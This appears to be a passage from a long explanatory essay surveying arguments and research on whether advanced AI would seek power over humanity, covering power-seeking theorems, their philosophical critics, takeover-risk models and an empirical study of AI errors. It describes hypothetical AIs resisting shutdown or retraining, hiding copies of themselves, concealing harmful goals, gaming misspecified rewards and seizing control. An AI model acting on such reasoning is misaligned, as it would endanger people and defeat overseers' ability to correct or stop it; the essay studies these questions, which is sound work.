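That figure applies to cases where people are obstacles or use resources. Greenblatt doesn't expect a tiny amount of kindness to make much difference to an AI that saw people as a threat. He guesses that if industrial expansion didn't cause extinction, the takeover itself would kill around a quarter of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone. Like Christiano, he expects a weaker AI to kill more people. He adds a 4% chance that an AI would cause extinction because it wanted people dead, or wanted to do something to them that amounted to killing them. In total, he puts the chance of extinction after an AI takeover at about 25%, and expects about half of all people to die.

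Greenblatt describes his notes as speculative and written without much effort, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but their relative sizes are more useful. He puts the risk of extinction from fighting for power, the scenario in the spider comparison, at about a third of the risk from industry. Fighting matters much more for deaths short of extinction.

### Surviving without control

Most of the alternatives to killing would still leave people much worse off than a spider that someone has put out in the garden. The spider gets back everything it had before it came indoors. If an AI contained people, they would lose their most advanced technology, and the AI would decide what else they could have. Beekeepers have similar control over bees, since they choose where the hive stands and take the honey.

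An AI with only a slight wish to keep people alive might do so using as few resources as possible. Greenblatt suggests that it might boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter. It might also scan their brains and run them as computer programs, perhaps using a trillionth of its resources. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so all of humanity needs roughly 800 billion watts. That is about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, although growing food would take much more. An AI could therefore keep everyone alive and still take nearly all the sunlight.

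Bargaining is different, because a deal could leave people in charge of much of their own lives. But people get good terms only while they are strong enough to refuse a worse offer. In the four-year example, the most the AI would have to leave people is 0.20 units out of the last three, which is less than 7%.

Greenblatt thinks people should act much the same whether an AI takeover has a 10% or a 90% chance of causing extinction, since they would lose control of the future either way. Soares also cares most about that loss. A commenter on his essay objects that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. The commenter adds that telling people they will almost certainly die is misleading if it isn't true.

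## Does it follow that most advanced AIs would seek power over humans?

Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally that power helps with almost any goal. But most advanced AIs might find power useful without taking it from people, just as most people find money useful without stealing it. To show that they would take it, we need a further premise, either that the AIs would care little about harming people or that they would lose a great deal by leaving people in charge. Several researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AIs would tend to seek power, but their critics doubt that the proofs show much about power over people.

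### A robot in a hallway

The best-known theorem about power-seeking comes from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). Its model is taken from reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns from numerical rewards. At any moment the AI is in some *state*, a full description of its situation, and it chooses an *action*, which leads to the next state. A *reward function* gives each state a number. A *policy* assigns an action to every state, and it is *optimal* if no other policy yields more reward.

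Suppose a robot stands in a hallway. If it goes left, its owners switch it off for good. If it goes right, it reaches a landing with doors to a library, a workshop and a greenhouse, and it stays forever in whichever room it enters. Counting shutdown, the robot could end up in any of four states. Let their rewards be 9, 5, 2 and 0 in some order, and suppose the robot is so patient that only its final state matters to it. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards.

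| State with the reward of 9 | Number of arrangements | Best direction |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 6 | Left |
| Library | 6 | Right |
| Workshop | 6 | Right |
| Greenhouse | 6 | Right |

Going right is optimal for 18 of the 24 reward functions, or three quarters. The proportion is the same for any four different reward values, so if we draw all four at random from the same range, the probability that going right is optimal is also three quarters. The robot usually stays on because the highest reward is more likely to be behind one of three doors than in shutdown, so it doesn't need to value survival for its own sake.

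The theorem guarantees less than three quarters. Turner and colleagues prove that in cases like this one, at least as many arrangements favour staying on as favour shutdown. But the theorem also covers environments too large to count by hand. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a ghost may kill the player at once if the player goes left, while going right keeps thousands of other endings open. Most ways of assigning rewards make it best to avoid the ghost, although most of them look nothing like the game's usual score.

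Here, the "power" of a state is roughly the reward per step that an optimal agent could collect from there on, averaged over many possible reward functions. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 0.5, the average of one such number. The landing has a power of 0.75, the average of the highest of three. By this definition, the robot seeks power when it goes right, although it hasn't taken anything from anyone.

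### What the theorem leaves open

The result depends on how much the robot cares about future rewards. If it cared only about its next step, it would compare shutdown with standing on the landing, and random rewards would favour each equally often. Turner and colleagues also assume that the agent always knows which state it is in and follows an optimal policy. They acknowledge that most real tasks don't meet the first condition and even superhuman AI systems rarely meet the second, but they expect their main conclusions to hold anyway.

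The hallway also contains no one who could lose power or resources. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at everyone else's expense, but they say they don't yet formally understand whether or when agents that seek power in their sense would take it from others. Keeping options open can even lead an agent to protect things. They suggest that an optimal robot in a room with a vase would tend not to break it straight away, because breaking it would leave the robot with fewer options.

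*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that the agent behaves optimally. It considers any decision-making process with settings that someone can change, such as the reward function. The process is *retargetable* away from shutdown if every setting that leads to shutdown has variants that lead elsewhere. If each of those settings has three such variants that it shares with no other, then settings that keep the agent on outnumber settings that lead to shutdown by at least three to one. In the hallway, the count was 18 to 6, exactly that ratio.

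An agent can meet this condition without being clever. In a simplified Pac-Man, the game ends when the player dies, reaches a cherry or reaches an apple. An agent that picks one of these endings at random survives two times out of three, and it meets the condition. So the result applies very widely, but some of the agents it covers don't want anything, including power.

The theorem does not apply to an agent that chooses shutdown under every setting, which Turner and Tadepalli call "stubborn". They speculate that training methods will become more retargetable as they become more useful. This seems likely for most behaviour, since companies want one method that can produce AIs for many jobs. But a company might also want an AI that it can move from accounting to chemistry and that accepts shutdown in both jobs. The theorem doesn't rule out such an AI, though it doesn't show how to build one.

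### Turner's second thoughts

Turner has since changed his mind about part of this work. Another researcher had told him that thinking about optimal policies at all was misguided, because real systems never come near them. The researcher gave the example of human evolution, where the best possible brain for having descendants would probably contain an enormous amount of knowledge at birth, but we learn nothing from this about how people actually behave.

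At first Turner defended his approach. He replied that physicists can learn something about a cow rolling downhill by treating it as a sphere, and that researchers could likewise start with perfect agents and add the imperfections later. He also said he could not predict how the chess champion Garry Kasparov would open a game, but could be sure that Kasparov wouldn't let him win in two moves. In the same way, he thought, we could be fairly sure that a very capable AI wouldn't miss an obvious advantage in staying switched on. Turner later wrote that the other researcher had been "very right", and that not listening had been a serious error that made his own work much less influential.

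The objection is that an AI trained with rewards may not behave like the optimal policy for those rewards, as Turner and Tadepalli had already noted in 2022. Rewards change a system during training, but the trained system need not be trying to get rewards. Similarly, a child whose parents reward reading with sweets may end up loving books.

Turner still thinks the theorems are informative about an AI that plans to achieve goals of its own. He now rejects the idea that instrumental convergence comes from the nature of the world, regardless of the AI's psychology, but he doesn't claim that advanced AI is safe. The informal argument still applies, but only to an AI that cares about finishing its job. Such an AI doesn't have to be perfect to notice that it can't finish the job after shutdown.

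### The claim that the argument needs

In June 2026 the philosopher David Thorstad criticized this whole line of reasoning in detail in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He begins with Bostrom's definition of instrumental convergence, which combines a claim about what would help agents with a claim about what they are likely to pursue. Thorstad separates these two claims and adds a third, much stronger one, which he thinks the argument for catastrophe needs. People's attitudes to money show how much the claims differ.

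| Thorstad's name for the claim | A version about people and money | The version about AIs and power |
|---|---|---|
| Goal Realization | Money would help most people get what they want | Power would help AIs with many different goals |
| Goal Pursuit | Most people try to get some money | Many AIs would try to get some power |
| Catastrophic Goal Pursuit | Many people would ruin everyone else to get money | Many AIs would seek so much power that success would permanently disempower humanity |

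The first two claims about money are true, and the third is false. Thorstad says money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An AI with similar values could become powerful enough to escape any punishment and still leave people in charge.

Defenders of the argument can reply that they are worried about misaligned AI, which may not care about fairness at all. Thorstad considers this reply at length because it is one of the most common informal defences of the strong claim.

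### How misaligned would an AI have to be?

The reply's two premises are that people will soon build and use many misaligned AIs, and that misaligned AIs would probably seek enough power to disempower humanity. Thorstad objects that the two premises are plausible only if "misaligned" means different things in each. An AI that cared slightly too much about whether people drink green tea would be misaligned, and it wouldn't be surprising if people built AIs with faults that small. But such an AI would have no reason to overthrow anyone.

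Thorstad suggests that the second premise is plausible only if misalignment is much more severe. The AI might give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or it might weigh that harm reasonably but value something else so highly that it outweighs the harm. For example, an AI might count the loss of human freedom as minus a million and each new theorem as plus one. It would take over if doing so let it prove an extra ten million theorems, but not if it could prove only an extra hundred thousand.

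One reason Thorstad considers for expecting such severe faults is that developers may reward the wrong thing. Russell imagines a superintelligence that is asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone alive several tumours so that it can test drugs. Less dramatic cases have already happened. Researchers wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the top of the red brick. The system instead turned the red brick on its end and then let it fall.

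Another reason is that an AI may learn a goal that works in training but goes wrong elsewhere. One system that was trained to open chests with keys also learned collecting keys as a goal. When researchers put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another system learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful. In a new environment, it kept chopping as fast as it could until it had destroyed the forest.

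Thorstad accepts that faults like these will continue to some extent, but he thinks very simple systems are a poor guide to a superintelligence. Language models have learned from text about nearly every area of human life and can explain why it would be wrong to give people tumours. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he describes as far from the best, to suppose it was superintelligent and aimed only to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It proposed sensible strategies, and when he suggested infecting everyone with tumours, it refused and gave moral reasons.

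This is good evidence that a modern AI would understand what Russell's request meant, but weak evidence about what it would do, because an AI that secretly wanted power would have every reason to give the same answer. Thorstad makes this point himself when he discusses how hard it is to detect bad goals. Many of the people he disagrees with don't expect a superintelligence to misunderstand anyone. MIRI worries that it would know exactly what people meant and want something else.

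Thorstad objects to the premise that misalignment would be severe. The best reply is that an AI may understand morality without caring much about it. Thorstad answers that severe misalignment still needs to be shown, which seems fair. The fallen Lego brick isn't enough to show it, though GPT-4o's answers don't rule it out either.

### Would avoiding shutdown lead to taking over?

Thorstad next asks whether the theorem by Turner and colleagues can establish the strong claim instead. He thinks it is mostly relevant to why people couldn't stop an AI that was already trying to disempower humanity, since a tendency to avoid shutdown would help explain that. But the tendency doesn't show that an AI would try to disempower anyone. Nor does seeking "power" in the theorem's special sense, since an AI that seeks a better position for achieving its goals might have the goal of saving the whales.

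The best reply is that an AI that resists shutdown is already in conflict with the people who want to switch it off. They are a threat to it, and it may decide that it can't be safe until they can no longer try again. Thorstad grants that the argument would work if AIs thought they had to disempower humanity completely to prevent shutdown. This is close to what the spider comparison assumes, but the theorem doesn't establish it. An AI might be able to avoid shutdown by hiding a copy of itself or becoming too useful to switch off, and it could then leave humans with most of their power.

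### Dreamland

Thorstad next objects that the theorem depends on the number of states, which people can change. He proposes replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. Each state is some activity inside the machine, such as counting sheep. An AI that enters Dreamland can move freely between these states but can never leave.

Suppose the robot's owners replace shutdown in the hallway with a Dreamland of nine states. The robot could now end up in twelve places, nine in Dreamland and three behind the doors on the landing. If we assign rewards at random, the highest is in Dreamland three quarters of the time. The robot would therefore usually choose to enter Dreamland and stay there forever, by the same reasoning that led us to expect it to avoid shutdown.

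Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with an awkward choice. If they accept the prediction, then people can easily make AI safe by offering it Dreamland. If they say that a sophisticated AI would see the nine states as much the same and value them similarly, then they no longer treat every arrangement of rewards as equally important, which is how they concluded that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown.

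I would be surprised if any AI company adopted this plan, and Thorstad isn't really recommending it.

 

Dreamland challenges the premise that we can learn what an AI would do by counting the states it could reach, but the informal argument doesn't depend on counting. Omohundro's chess robot would avoid both Dreamland and shutdown because it would win no games in either state.

### Could the AI easily have had other values?

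Even when the count is right, we may learn little from it about any real AI. Thorstad imagines that he could help an old lady cross the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and that he values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. There are 24 ways to assign the four values to the four outcomes, and in 18 of them a crime gets the highest value, the same figures as in the hallway example. But this doesn't mean that he had a three in four chance of becoming a criminal, or that the chance would rise if someone thought of more crimes, because his upbringing and his ability to learn right from wrong made some arrangements far more likely than others.

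Thorstad thinks the same would be true of a superintelligence, which would need much less than perfect training to learn that accepting shutdown is better than disempowering humanity. He is disputing the premise that an AI could easily have ended up with any of the rearranged values. Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They wrote that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so we shouldn't expect an arbitrary one, but that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

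The count could still matter when training fails. Suppose training gives an AI the intended values nine times in ten, and otherwise leaves it with values as random as the rewards in the hallway. Three quarters of the failures, or 7.5% of all the AIs, would then avoid shutdown. But failed training may usually produce something close to the intended values, as a bad upbringing usually produces a flawed person rather than someone who thinks murder is best. In that case the figure would be much lower. To estimate it, we need to know how training goes wrong, but the theorem doesn't model training.

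### Can an AI be both wise and foolish?

An earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), also criticizes how the theorems portray AI. They are supposed to apply to an agent wise enough to defeat humanity, but the agent in the models is too simple to represent any moral reason not to. Scientists use similar models for much of animal behavior but consider them badly incomplete for people. Thorstad thinks describing a mind able to outwit everyone would take a far richer model.

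Defenders can answer with the orthogonality thesis, since an AI might understand every moral reason and not be moved by any. Thorstad accepts that someone could argue for this, but says that the theorems only assume it. A richer model wouldn't necessarily be more reassuring, because an AI that reasons better is also better at finding ways to take power.

The same paper discusses a 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares that puts the worry about resources in mathematical form. The model divides the universe into regions and lets a superintelligence move resources between them. If the AI doesn't care what happens in a region, it will drain that region whenever it can use the resources better elsewhere. People who lived there would lose everything without ever having been a threat.

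Thorstad accepts that a result of this kind might support the strong claim if its assumptions were true. But he thinks it would do so because of how the AI makes tradeoffs, not because of instrumental convergence. The AI drains the region because it doesn't care about the people in it, so anyone who uses the model to predict a catastrophe must first show that an AI would be that indifferent.

### What would random desires favour?

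Another philosopher, J. Dmitri Gallow, tests instrumental convergence without assuming what an AI wants. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow supposes that an agent's desires are random and uses decision theory to work out which choices they would tend to favour. According to Thorstad, Gallow finds a tendency only towards keeping options open, keeping the same desires and leaving less to chance, not towards gaining power over other people.

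Random desires would slightly favour leaving less to chance. For example, suppose an AI can choose outcome A, outcome B, or a coin toss between outcomes C and D, and it values each outcome at a random number between 0 and 1. The coin toss is the best choice about 29% of the time, while A and B are each best about 35% of the time. This is because the toss is worth the average of two random numbers, and an average is less likely to be very high than a single number is.

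Someone might argue that these tendencies would still lead an AI to seek power over people, because people are unpredictable and might close off its options, and controlling them would leave less to chance. But Thorstad reports Gallow's reply that disempowering humans could also close off options, because the AI would have fewer agents to interact with. He adds that a tendency to keep options open is not a tendency to make them as secure as possible. For example, a person may choose a flat with a spare room in case a friend visits, without doing everything possible to make sure the friend can always come.

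Gallow's result is a problem for the view that rationality alone would make an AI seek power, whatever it wanted. The best reply is that nobody expects companies to build AIs with random desires. MIRI expects them to build AIs that pursue long and difficult projects, and resources would probably help with most of those. But an argument based on how companies train AI also has to account for their training it to be helpful and to avoid harming people. Gallow's result doesn't show which kind of training would matter more.

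### When is power best for every goal?

Christian Tarsney, a philosopher who works on decision theory, thinks the critics have gone slightly too far. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), he agrees that nobody had yet given a satisfactory general proof that power is useful for most goals. The existing theorems assume particular kinds of goals, such as collecting rewards that add up over time, or particular environments, such as a universe of separate regions. But he tries to state the idea more generally and finds that it contains "at least an element of truth".

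In Tarsney's model, an agent faces a series of choices and chance events that ends in one of a limited number of outcomes. The agent gives each outcome a utility between 0 and 1 and makes the choices with the highest expected utility. Because we don't know the agent's goals, Tarsney draws these utilities at random, favouring no outcome over another and ruling out no possible goal. He then asks whether the agent would be more likely than not to choose power.

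There is often no general answer, because we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing what it wants. Suppose an AI could gain control of either a shipping company or a television network. An AI that wanted to move iron ore would find the shipping company more useful, while one that wanted to change people's opinions would prefer the network. We couldn't predict which one an AI would choose just from knowing that it seeks power.

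The problem disappears when one of the options is absolute power. An agent that can bring about any outcome can bring about the one it likes best, so no other option could be better for it, whatever its goals are. This is why Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence is more useful for predicting what an AI will do if it has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. The objections about Dreamland and rearranged values don't apply here, because an option that is best for every goal is best however we count the goals.

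### Is taking power worth the risk?

An AI that tries to seize absolute power might fail. Suppose that it would get a utility of 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed, and that *q* is its chance of success. The attempt is then worth *q* to the AI. Let *v* be the utility it would get by leaving people in charge. The attempt is worthwhile if

*q* > *v*

If we know nothing about the AI's goals, we might treat *v* as equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A takeover attempt with a 10% chance of success would then be worthwhile for 10% of possible AIs, and one with a 90% chance for 90% of them. Most AIs with random goals would therefore attempt a takeover if it would probably work, but not if it would probably fail. This is only an illustration, but it shows why a wide capability gap matters so much.

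However, real AIs need not have random goals. An AI that mostly wanted to help people might already get 0.99 of everything it could hope for, so attempting a takeover would make sense only if its chance of success were above 99%. A takeover also can't produce every outcome. If an AI wants people to govern themselves without interruption, it can't achieve this by overthrowing them, so the power it gains is not quite absolute. If the best it could get after a successful takeover were 0.6 and *v* were 0.99, it would leave people in charge even if it were certain to win.

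In Thorstad's bank robbery example, he refuses to rob the bank because he counts the harm to others against it. In Tarsney's model, an agent's utilities include everything it cares about, so an AI that shared Thorstad's scruples would have a high *v* and little to gain from a takeover. An AI without those scruples might have a low *v*. The model doesn't predict which kind companies will build.

The two philosophers also have different standards of proof. Thorstad wants a strong argument that a wide range of AIs would probably disempower humanity, especially since governments have begun to make policy on the assumption that AI might do so. Tarsney argues more cautiously that if most possible goals would lead an AI to seek power, and if it is hard to be sure what goals an AI has before releasing it, then developers shouldn't be extremely confident that a new AI won't seek power. He isn't sure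 how much weight to give the argument as a whole, because he thinks alignment may not be very difficult.

Both could be right. If 5% of advanced AIs would try to take all power from people, most would not, and Thorstad would be right to reject the strong claim. But nobody could safely assume that a particular new AI was among the other 95%, and one successful takeover might be enough to end human control.

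Tarsney describes three ways a superhuman AI that sought power could be catastrophic. People might lose control of their future, which could be a catastrophe in itself. The AI might use its power for a goal that leaves no room for people, such as turning the solar system into paperclips. Or it might kill or enslave people so that they could never threaten its power. Only the last resembles a parent killing a spider. For that to happen, besides wanting power, the AI would have to believe that people could still threaten it and that no milder way of stopping them would serve its goals as well.

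## Would an advanced AI have the kind of goals the argument needs?

An AI would seek power for some purpose, and many purposes would not be worth a takeover. The argument for harm usually assumes a goal with four features. The goal is stable, so the AI still has it years later. It concerns the outside world, not only what happens inside the machine. It extends far into the future. And the AI pursues it without limit, so no result is ever good enough for it to stop. In famous examples, such as the AI that makes paperclips forever, the goal has all four features, which makes it easy to overlook that a real AI's goal might lack some of them.

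### One cup of coffee or coffee forever

The robot that can't fetch coffee if it is "dead" has some reason to stop people from switching it off, but how strong that reason is depends on the job its owners gave it. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that they switch it off for good, and that an unfinished job has no value. The robot could try to seize control from everyone able to switch it off. It would be certain to finish the job if it succeeded, but its owners would switch it off at once if it failed. The attempt makes sense only if its chance of success is higher than the robot's chance of finishing the job without it.

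| What the owners ordered | Chance of finishing if the robot leaves people alone |
|---|---|
| One cup within five minutes | 99.99999% |
| Coffee always available for two years | 98% |
| Coffee always available for a century | 37% |
| Coffee always available for a thousand years | 0.004% |

The 1% figure is invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on it. With the first order, getting rid of people would improve the robot's chances by at most about one in ten million, so almost any risk of failure would make the attempt a mistake. With the last order, the robot is nearly certain to fail while people are in charge, so it would gamble on almost any plan for a takeover. The robot could be equally intelligent and equally indifferent to people in both cases.

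The other reasons for harm weaken in the same way when the goal is limited. A robot making one cup of coffee needs only a few grams of beans, but one that had to supply coffee forever might seek all the land where coffee grows, including land where people live.

A short deadline isn't enough on its own, though. In Bostrom's example, an AI that wanted exactly 32 paperclips kept acquiring resources to recount them. A robot that wanted to be as certain as possible that it had delivered one cup could likewise spend centuries checking. To be safe, it would also have to stop once it was sure enough. A modest quantity isn't enough either, because a robot that wanted to deliver just one cup a day forever would still have a reason to avoid being switched off.

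A goal about the machine's own internal state might be safer. If the robot cared only about its record of deliveries, it could write "delivered" and be finished, without needing anyone's land. But if it wanted to keep that entry forever, people who could erase it would be a threat.

Without a stable goal, the robot could hardly carry out a plan that took years, which gives people some protection. But it might keep gathering power even as its goals changed, because power is useful for many of them. If it wanted endless coffee this month and endless tea the next, power would help it get both.

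Most jobs people give machines are closer to the top of the table than the bottom. MIRI expects companies to build AI for longer and longer projects, but even with a two-year project, the robot would gain from attempting a takeover only if its chance of success were above 98%. So the argument needs a reason to think an AI would end up with a much more far-reaching goal than the ones people give it.

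### Does being rational make an AI pursue goals?

One proposed reason is that inconsistent behaviour is wasteful, so a capable AI would become more consistent and, as a result, more devoted to its goals. Omohundro's traveller, who kept driving between three cities, is one example. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives a less obvious one. A software assistant agrees to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week, then accepts an upgrade to $7 that adds morning classes, and finally takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user pays $6 a week for evenings alone, when the ordinary membership would have cost $5.

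Economists call a series of trades like this a *money pump*, because a seller who repeated it would keep collecting money and give nothing in return. Omohundro relied on the *coherence argument*, according to which an agent can avoid such losses by maximising expected utility. Many people conclude from this that advanced AI will be *goal-directed*, which Grace defines as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely.

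Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objects that we can describe any behaviour as maximising something. Grace illustrates his objection with a creature that lies on the ground and twitches. We could say that it gives a value of 1 to making exactly those twitches at exactly those moments, and 0 to everything else. It would then be perfectly rational and harmless. An airline could also say that it had pumped money out of a passenger who paid to fly to Paris and then paid to fly back, but the passenger wouldn't mind, because they wanted to visit Paris. Being rational doesn't determine what someone wants, so Shah concludes that we can't infer dangerous goals from the coherence argument.

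Grace accepts that the twitching creature is possible but thinks Shah's objection proves less than it seems to. Her first reason is that an argument can show some kinds of behaviour to be more likely without ruling any out. Her second is that behaviour which looks consistent from outside may come from conflicting preferences. She imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is happy sitting there. The other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, so neither partner will let the other drive off. We should expect the second car to move eventually, when the couple settle their argument. In the same way, if the gym assistant really prefers having money to wasting it, it has a reason to change, even though someone could invent a strange preference that would justify its purchases.

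Such changes could happen because an AI corrects itself, its makers correct it, or more consistent AIs outcompete the others. Grace expects the corrected AI to resemble the original but waste less effort. An AI that valued a red ball at somewhere between ten and fifteen blue balls would probably settle on a figure such as twelve, and would be very unlikely to develop an unrelated desire, such as riding a dolphin. Wasting less effort would also let it affect the world more, just as a company gets more done if it stops replacing its chief executive and all its plans every few months. So she guesses that pressure towards consistency is also pressure towards pursuing goals, and therefore at least weakly towards danger.

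She doesn't conclude that advanced AI will be goal-directed, because nobody knows how strong this pressure is. Humans have been around for hundreds of thousands of years and still make inconsistent choices. If a machine has only habits and nothing like preferences, the argument may not apply to it directly, but its makers could still remove its inconsistencies if they found them expensive.

Even strong pressure wouldn't supply all four features of the goal. A robot that wants one cup of coffee and then nothing more is consistent, and no sequence of trades would make it want coffee for a thousand years. A consistent AI could also follow rules. In *Instrumental Convergence and Machine Morality, in Washington and Silicon Valley*, Clark describes a seminar on alignment where a discussion of mathematical theorems led to the claim that everyone must reason by consequences. He was more persuaded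 by Immanuel Kant, who held that we should act only on principles that everyone could follow. A robot that refuses to push anyone aside to reach the coffee machine can rank every course of events in which it pushes someone below all those in which it doesn't. That ranking is consistent, and it would keep people safer than that of a robot that cared only about coffee.

### Does an AI have a reason to keep its goal?

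Coherence arguments concern an agent's preferences at one time. For a goal to be stable, the AI also has to keep it over time. Bostrom thought most AIs would have a reason to keep their goals, since a future self with a different goal would work towards that instead. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that this reasoning is mistaken.

Southan, Ward and Semler distinguish two kinds of rationality. *Means-rationality* is choosing suitable ways to achieve your ends, and *ends-rationality* is choosing your ends for good reasons. Bostrom's argument relies only on the first. Suppose the coffee robot can press a button at noon that will make it want to supply tea instead. Before noon it wants to supply coffee and works towards that. After noon it no longer has that goal, so it can't be failing to pursue a goal it has. Dropping a goal is therefore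 not in itself a failure of means-rationality. They call this the *timing problem*.

The natural reply is that the robot still wants coffee when it presses the button. It can foresee that pressing will lead to less coffee, so pressing seems like a bad choice by its own standards. Someone who longs to finish a novel would make the same mistake by taking a pill that removed all interest in writing. A defender of the timing problem could answer that pressing the button and giving up the goal of getting coffee are a single event, so the robot never neglects a goal it still has.

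That answer is more convincing for an agent that simply changes its mind than for one that knows others plan to change its goal. If the owners tell the robot on Monday that they will retrain it on Friday, it will still want coffee for four days and could use that time to prevent the retraining. The second case is the one that matters for the comparison with spiders, because people who can retrain an AI are a threat to its goal. The timing problem therefore weakens the claim that an AI would never change its own goals more than it weakens the claim that an AI would resist people who tried to change them.

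Even if the argument were right about both, it would not be wholly reassuring. An AI that started out caring about people would have no more reason to keep its goal than one that cared about paperclips.

### Consistent errors and scattered errors

These arguments are about hypothetical machines, and some critics distrust them for that reason. In the post *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, Arepo (2026), who disclaims expertise in the field, places instrumental convergence among sweeping predictions that people made before they had evidence, and says such predictions have seldom come true. Researchers can now at least measure whether the mistakes of real AI systems look like the pursuit of a wrong goal.

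Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, did this by splitting errors into two parts. Their method is easiest to see with a kitchen scale. Suppose one scale always reads 3 grams too high. Another reads 3 grams too high half the time and 3 grams too low the other half. The average squared error is 9 for both, but the first scale is consistently wrong, while the second is right on average and wrong in a scattered way. Statisticians call the consistent part *bias* and the scattered part *variance*:

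error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues define *error-incoherence* as the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 for the first scale and 1 for the second. An AI that steadily pursued the wrong goal would score low, and one that failed differently each time, which they call a hot mess, would score high.

The researchers tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3, with up to 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, repairing real software, and answering questions about how an AI should behave in safety-related situations. For most tasks, they collected at least 30 answers to every question to measure how much each model's answers varied.

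The longer the models spent reasoning or acting, the more of their error was scattered. Difficulty explains part of this, because models reason for longer on hard questions, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were substantially more scattered, though about as accurate.

The effect of size was less clear. On easy general-knowledge questions, scattered errors made up a smaller share of the total in larger Qwen3 models. On the hardest questions that share stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models of various sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger models got closer to the lowest point, and their bias (consistent error) fell much faster with size than their variance (scattered error). The models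 seemed to learn what the goal was sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily over many steps.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI may sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, but is less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. If they are right, that counts against the comparison with spiders. An AI would probably have to carry out a long plan to remove humanity as a threat, and the models they studied were least consistent over long sequences of actions. An accident could still kill people, but not because they were a threat, an obstacle or a source of anything the AI wanted.

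One reason to be careful with that conclusion is that error-incoherence is the share of an AI's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while the AI becomes steadier. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 6 and a variance of 4, and a larger one has a squared bias of 0.5 and a variance of 1.5. The share rises from 40% to 75%, but the variance itself falls by more than half. The larger model would be better at carrying out a long plan, including a harmful one.

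The tests were also unlikely to find a badly chosen goal. The researchers needed tasks with a known target, such as a correct answer or a program that passes its tests, and they think the models' training had aimed at roughly the right thing for these tasks. They acknowledge that where training rewards the wrong thing, consistent error could come to dominate as models improve, because other errors would shrink towards zero. An AI hiding a harmful goal could also answer science questions correctly, so measuring its errors on them would not reveal the goal.

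Scattered errors can be corrected, too. When Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to the same question, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. They point out that an AI acting in the world usually can't undo an action and try again. But it could draft a plan 32 times and compare the drafts before acting. Companies also have good reason to reduce scattered errors, since customers want an assistant that behaves consistently. Grace describes this kind of pressure, and its eventual effects may not be visible in the study's models, which were all released in 2025.

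### Does intelligence bring a wish to dominate?

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, thinks people make a more basic mistake about AI's goals. Commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* quote him mocking the idea that "an intelligent tool will develop an alpha-male lust for domination". A good reason to agree with him is that humans compete for rank at least partly because evolution favoured ancestors who won such contests. A chess program has no such evolutionary history, and it can beat any human player without wanting to rule people.

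In September 2026 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged Pinker on X to a public debate about the danger. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), saying that formal debates are a spectator sport and a poor way of finding the truth. He stood by his view that most stories of AI doom are "preposterous", beginning with the one in which an AI turns human bodies into paperclips. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, he argues in the letter that people who tell such stories confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. The site also reports that he admits he underestimated what language models would be able to do, and that he takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly restrained AI agents seriously.

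Pinker's opponents agree with him that intelligence doesn't bring a love of power. If the orthogonality thesis is right, it doesn't bring kindness either. But the commenters who quote Pinker reply that he has overlooked instrumental convergence, since an AI might seek control as a means to its other goals without enjoying it.

In *AI 2027*, a forecast from April 2025 that Alexander helped to write, a superintelligence covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, and in 2030 it kills everyone with biological weapons. Pinker (2026) opens his longer rejoinder from November 2026, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, with this passage. The AI kills people because it finds them "too much of an impediment", not because it lusts for domination, so they are an obstacle to it rather than a threat. A critic of the scenario therefore has to dispute that an AI would want factories without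 limit, the fourth feature the argument assumes, and can't just say that machines lack a drive for power.

Pinker also objects that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a single quantity that can increase until it amounts to knowing everything. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

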